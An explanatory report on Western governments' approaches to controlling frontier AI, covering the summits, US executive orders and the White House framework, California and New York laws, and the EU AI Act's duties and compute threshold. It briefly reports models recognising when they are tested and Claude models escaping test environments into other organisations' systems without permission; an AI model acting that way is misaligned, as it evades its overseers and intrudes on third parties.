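# How Western governments agree and disagree on controlling advanced AI

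## What governments are trying to control, and where they meet to discuss it

Governments are using laws, agreements and tests to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Japan and several of their partners accept that these models carry serious risks. They disagree on whether control should lie with the company that builds a model, the government of the country where that company is based, or several governments together. They also disagree on whether the rules should be legally binding.

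Such models are usually called frontier models. Governments agreed on a loose definition in November 2023, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) whose abilities equal or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop meeting it when competitors improve. Some governments wanted a more definite test. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation that went into training, while a US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. The same model can therefore count as a frontier model in one place but not in another.

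### How developers build a frontier model, and where governments can step in

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides development into stages. The developer first collects and filters huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or computer code that works. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT,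 for example, adds a chat window, web access and filters to the GPT-5 model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Governments can intervene at several points along this path:

- **Chips.** Pre-training needs so many of them that a government can slow a foreign developer by restricting the supply. Export controls do this.
- **Training.** A government can require a developer to report a large training run, or to guard the weights against theft.
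- **Testing.** The developer, or a government body, can check a model for dangerous abilities before release.
- **Release.** A government can attach conditions to a launch, or delay it.
- **Use.** The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and report serious incidents to the authorities.

None of these points is enough by itself. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens chip controls. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the technique can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights are secret. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world. And a rule that applies only at release misses the period when a company already uses a model internally, usually with little outside knowledge of it.

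A government's options after a model is released depend heavily on whether the weights are public. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records. If it uses a closed model such as GPT-5, it sends each record to servers run by the developer or a licensed host. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can log requests, block some of them, update the model or end the hospital's access. If the hospital uses an open-weight model such as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, it downloads the weights. It can then run the model on its own machines without an internet connection and retrain it on its own data. Moonshot can't see any of this or take the weights back.

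### The risks that governments cite

Cyberattacks are the most immediate concern. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, and the experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

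The fear with chemical and biological weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to need an expert. The evidence for this is less direct. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out this kind of help to novices through their own tests. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that a model can provide such help. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still hinder an attacker.

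Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The February 2026 review concluded that existing systems could not yet cause this, though they were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also found that models more often recognised when they were being tested, which means testers could miss dangerous abilities. The review used evidence published before December 2025, so its findings do not cover the models of 2026. By September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland were worried enough to launch a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

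The term "systemic risk" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the AI Act, it means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses.

### Laws, voluntary commitments and declarations

Governments have used instruments of very different strength, and news reports often call all of them "agreements".

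Binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce. The AI Act is the main example for frontier models. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Treaties are also binding law, but signing one usually only announces an intention. A state takes on the duties once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force.

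A voluntary commitment is a promise, usually by a company, to behave in a certain way. It can be quite specific, and a company that breaks it may damage its reputation or lose customers, but no regulator can fine it. A political declaration is a statement by governments of what they believe or intend. It rarely contains anything precise enough to break, but officials still use declarations to justify new institutions and budgets.

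In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. Most were not legally required to do so, but a few jurisdictions have started to make parts of the practice law.

The only treaty among the instruments in the table below is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Irish Tech News reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first signatories, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. Ratification has been slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose entries run to June 2026, lists Canada and Japan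 as having signed but not ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, before it takes effect. Its purpose is broader than controlling frontier models, as it aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| Forum | Who takes part | Main instruments on advanced AI | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the EU | Statements by leaders and ministers; the Hiroshima Process, with its voluntary code of conduct | No |
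| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | AI Principles; reporting and policy research | No, the principles are recommendations |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites; 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023, about 90 states and organisations in 2026 | Declarations; company commitments | No |
| International Network | Government AI testing bodies | Joint testing and shared methods | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others can join the convention | Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | Yes, states that ratify, once it is in force |
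| United Nations | Nearly all states | General Assembly resolutions; Global Dialogue on AI Governance; scientific panel | Not through these instruments |

The UN's role is recent. In July 2026 its scientific panel issued a preliminary report, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among its sources. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva the same month and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But the AI summits got the attention for most of the period since 2023.

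### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also accepted that each country might regulate in its own way, which was probably necessary for the United States, the EU and China all to sign.

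The summit had two lasting results: the scientific review led by Bengio that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. A minister reported both to the UK Parliament.

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. The smaller group, made up of the G7, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, also agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes, as Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* records. In the ministerial statement, governments agreed for the first time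 to work on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities become a severe danger without precautions. Their two examples were substantial help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. China attended but does not appear among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Companies made the more concrete promises. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations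 joined later.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA), each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It also agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit. If no precaution could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

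That last promise is strong, but the company decides when it applies. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed it. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time and said regulation would have to accompany them.

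France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, shifted the discussion to access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Safety took up one short paragraph of the final statement, in which the signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul. The statement does not mention the shared thresholds that ministers had wanted to discuss by then. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the discussion of risks had been pushed aside. France also had an economic aim, and its government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

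The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the statement (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India, Canada, Japan and France, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told The Guardian that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security, as HCAMag reported in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson also said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, and Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Washington gave no immediate formal explanation, but Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to warn against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). Britain wanted more substance on security, while the United States,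 judging by Vance's speech, objected to regulation itself.

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). This time both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia and the EU. Within days, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed it (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

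*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI: affordable computing, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" favours technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not use the words "frontier" or "safety", and it does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its initiatives are voluntary, and Daily Sabah, in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), found no concrete commitments among them.

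The New Delhi declaration probably drew more signatures because it required very little of anyone, not because agreement was growing. Bletchley had fewer than a third as many signatories, but they agreed on a much more specific account of the dangers. In the autumn of 2026, governments that still wanted joint limits on frontier models sought them outside the summit series, through the Norwegian and Finnish call and then the Paris Call of 9 November. The next summit in the series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

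## The United States: voluntary testing and the race with China

Most leading frontier developers are American, yet no federal law makes them test a model or show it to anyone before release. President Donald Trump's administration has instead asked a small group of companies to voluntarily let the government examine their strongest models. The administration has worked mainly through executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order can change what officials do, but it can't create a new duty for a private company unless Congress has already authorized it. The next president can also revoke the order.

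### The administration's case, and its opponents'

The administration's case starts with China. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". In this view, leadership is itself a safety goal. If American companies are ahead, American officials can learn about a dangerous ability while it is still inside a company they can talk to, and can repair vulnerable software before a hostile state gets a similar model. If China is ahead, they find out later and have to live with standards that others wrote. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

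The administration believes licensing would put that lead at risk. An agency would have to decide what counts as safe, hire people who can judge it and delay each new model while they assessed it. In his June 2026 order, Trump credited America's lead to its refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Because only a few companies build frontier models, the government can also deal with them directly. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

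Domestic opponents reply that being first doesn't make a model safe. Some of the companies whose lead is supposed to protect the country have reported incidents during testing. By late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month for a coordinated slowdown because new models need more time for proper evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Clayton rejected the idea, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy."

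Other critics object to the reliance on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues that the United States should not accept AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If a company and an intelligence agency agree in private that a model is safe enough, nobody else can check their reasoning.

The argument about the race with China is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up. It is much weaker against lighter duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting a serious incident, because these take some staff time but do not delay a release.

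### From the Biden order to the order against state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first federal attempt to oversee frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end the measures agencies had taken under it. The White House still describes Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful" in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

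The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres, and international diplomacy and security. The plan called for agencies to find and remove regulations that hold AI back, and it encouraged developers to publish model weights. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Testing therefore continued after the Biden order ended, but companies no longer had to take part.

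Most of Trump's AI orders concern other things:

| Date | Subject of the order |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Revokes earlier orders, including Biden's order on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Ends measures that agencies took under the Biden order |
| 15 April 2025 | Simplifies federal purchasing |
| 23 April 2025 | AI education for young people |
| 23 July 2025 | Three orders: permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models that agencies use |
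| 30 September 2025 | AI in research on childhood cancer |
| 24 November 2025 | The Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science |
| 11 December 2025 | Action against state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Cyber defence and voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 29 September 2026 | Replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" |

The December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws. The White House objected to the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that companies face when each state writes its own. Congress can solve this by pre-emption, which means passing a federal law that overrides the state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president can't pre-empt state law by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and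 the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. The government was also becoming a large customer for AI. In May, the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

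Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) relayed reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's "AI czar" until March, had raised concerns. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, attributed the delay to fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The main change was to let the government have a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay, since Trump had signed "practically the same document".

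The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets out the process for frontier models:

1. **The benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop classified tests of how good a model is at advanced cyber operations.
2. **The threshold.** The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
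3. **The question.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer may never see the full test.
4. **Early access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets.
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that get the model next, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

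Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. For example, a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in banking software would go first to the government, then perhaps to some banks and security companies that could fix the flaws, and then to everyone else. The order also supports defenders by creating a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies share the vulnerabilities they find and coordinate repairs, and by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

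The threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

The order also bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This reassures companies, but it applies only to that section, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

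The arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the influence of the institutions behind it, including the NSA with its classified benchmarks. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that three weeks after the signing, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others did. Companies that sell to the military, or hope to, also have an obvious reason to agree.

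Two more directives followed in June, one on foreign access to American models and the other a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the memorandum and the 2 June order as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first given companies a relatively free hand.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

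The 60 days ran out at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, yet the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

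Staff from the White House went through the framework with companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were there, and those present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
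- Open models are outside it.
- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- The government would rather see a model close to release than an early version.

This definition does not quite match the June order, which relies on a cyber threshold. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, or it could be loose wording from people describing a document from memory. Nobody can tell which without the text. The preference for nearly finished models leaves officials little time to ask for changes.

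Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because if the NSA published its benchmarks, foreign governments would learn which abilities worry it most and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But this doesn't explain why other details have to be private, such as how officials choose trusted partners or whether an allied government can be one. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together amount to a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

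Smaller developers had a more practical complaint, which was that the largest companies had read the rules and could plan around them, while their competitors could not. By early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not done so on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It is also hard to tell how much testing has taken place. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

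### The industry accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order changes the term federal agencies use and does not regulate anyone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed the same day, has more substance. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

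The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
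3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. Five of the six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and the accord mainly adds a firm requirement for an outside auditor. It also covers risks during training, which the government's 30-day preview mostly misses. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a government agency a role. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

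Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise it from outside government. Trump wanted the Force to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

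The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". A report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around February 2027. Riley noted that its recommendations will concern powers agencies already hold, which suggests the administration was not planning to ask Congress for new ones.

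The Force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused, because no federal law on frontier models requires such reports, although a California law does.

### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law defines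 a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Developers have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't approve models before release, so the law is much less restrictive than the licensing that the administration fears.

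New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Hochul negotiated changes that made it similar to California's law, but its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Two states can in effect set rules for frontier AI across the whole country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and a safety framework that a company publishes for one state is available to everyone. The two laws are also similar, which weakens the complaint about inconsistent rules, at least for frontier models. The complaint is stronger when applied to the many other state AI laws, on subjects such as hiring, children and deepfakes. The administration's best-known court case concerns one of these other laws. The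 Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Federal proposals differ on how much to regulate AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. In March 2026 the White House published its own outline for a national law, listing its topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. The list does not mention testing frontier models. Around the time of the June order, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would set up a federal system of AI governance and temporarily pre-empt some state laws.

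### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

Amodei had signed the September accord, but by November he was asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government would be able to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

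This differs from the June order in focus as well as binding force. The order lets officials examine a finished model before outsiders use it. Amodei is more worried about how a company uses the model internally before then, when it can speed up the company's own research and help produce an even stronger model.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But a high threshold such as California's would exempt start-ups, and a rule against training a particular model would hurt Anthropic more than a company that is years from building such a model. The administration's framework is open to the same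 charge, because the largest companies helped write it and smaller ones could not read it.

### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, focusing mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), doubted that AI had decided many races, but found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well and industry-funded groups did poorly. It judged strong AI legislation to be much more likely than before.

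Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Sponsors could try to avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which a president is reluctant to reject as a whole. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need Republican support for a frontier law even if Trump were willing to sign it. Republicans such as Hawley might provide some. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

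Congress can do a good deal without the president's signature. Committees can call officials and company executives to testify, and WilmerHale expects them to use subpoenas. Committees could demand the August framework, and the intelligence committees could ask to see the NSA's benchmarks in closed session, although the administration might fight this in court. The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees.

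Blocking pre-emption is easier still. If Congress does nothing, the California and New York laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down. Trump needs Congress to override those laws, and Democrats need his signature for a binding federal law. Any such law passed before his term ends in January 2029 will therefore probably be a trade in which companies accept some federal duties and the states lose some of their powers. The discussion draft of June 2026 already resembled such a trade.

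## The European Union: binding duties on developers

The European Union already has the kind of law that the US Congress is only discussing. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the 27 member states, and further duties on the developers of the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these companies, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

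Most of the Act regulates uses of AI rather than models. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### The case for a law, and the objections

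Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company sets its own danger threshold and can change its approach later. It can keep its promise while that is easy and drop it when a competitor is about to overtake it. A law takes that choice away. By requiring every developer to test, it also protects careful ones, which would otherwise lose ground to a rival that skipped two months of testing. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that the AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

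Supporters also expect the law to create trust. A bank that builds a customer service tool on someone else's model can't examine the training data or repeat the safety tests. If the law requires the developer to document the model, and an authority can punish false documents, the bank has documentation it can rely on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) promises people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology". This claim is harder to check than the one about goodwill, since people trust or distrust AI for many reasons. The law has also been less predictable than its supporters hoped, since the EU postponed a large part of it in July 2026, days before that part was due to apply.

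Businesses object to the cost. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that complying had been a heavier burden than legislators expected, but blames delays in technical standards and national authorities. Those delays are problems for companies with high-risk systems. For a frontier developer, the cost of writing documents and running evaluations is small next to the cost of a training run.

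The objection about speed is stronger. Negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, and the Commission got its powers over models 32 months later. In that time developers went from building chatbots to building agents that work for hours on their own. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, by which time most of them will be obsolete.

Europe also has a small share of frontier AI development. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Critics conclude that the EU is regulating an industry it hardly has and making it harder to build one. Developers can also choose not to release their models in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation.

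But the small share also helps explain why the EU relies on law. Trump can call the heads of six AI companies to the White House and get them to sign something. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has much less to offer or threaten them with, apart from access to a market of about 450 million people, and the EU uses law to attach conditions to that access.

### Two levels of duty

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform those companies unless the model poses systemic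 risk.

None of this does much about catastrophic dangers. Article 55 does more, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers also have to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
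- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The large-scale harms that concern the European Commission include chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control, manipulates people or threatens their fundamental rights. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 covers only cyber capability.

Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. They are responsible for complying with the Act, and the Commission checks their compliance and punishes failures. This makes the Act stricter than the American system but quite far from the licensing that the Trump administration warns about.

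### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's line is ten times higher.

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the amount. A model's parameters are the weights it learns, and its training tokens are the words and pieces of words it reads. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then needs about four more to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. That gives the usual formula:

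training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the limit, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The example is close to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit.

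Once a developer knows that a model will exceed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that this particular model is not dangerous, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

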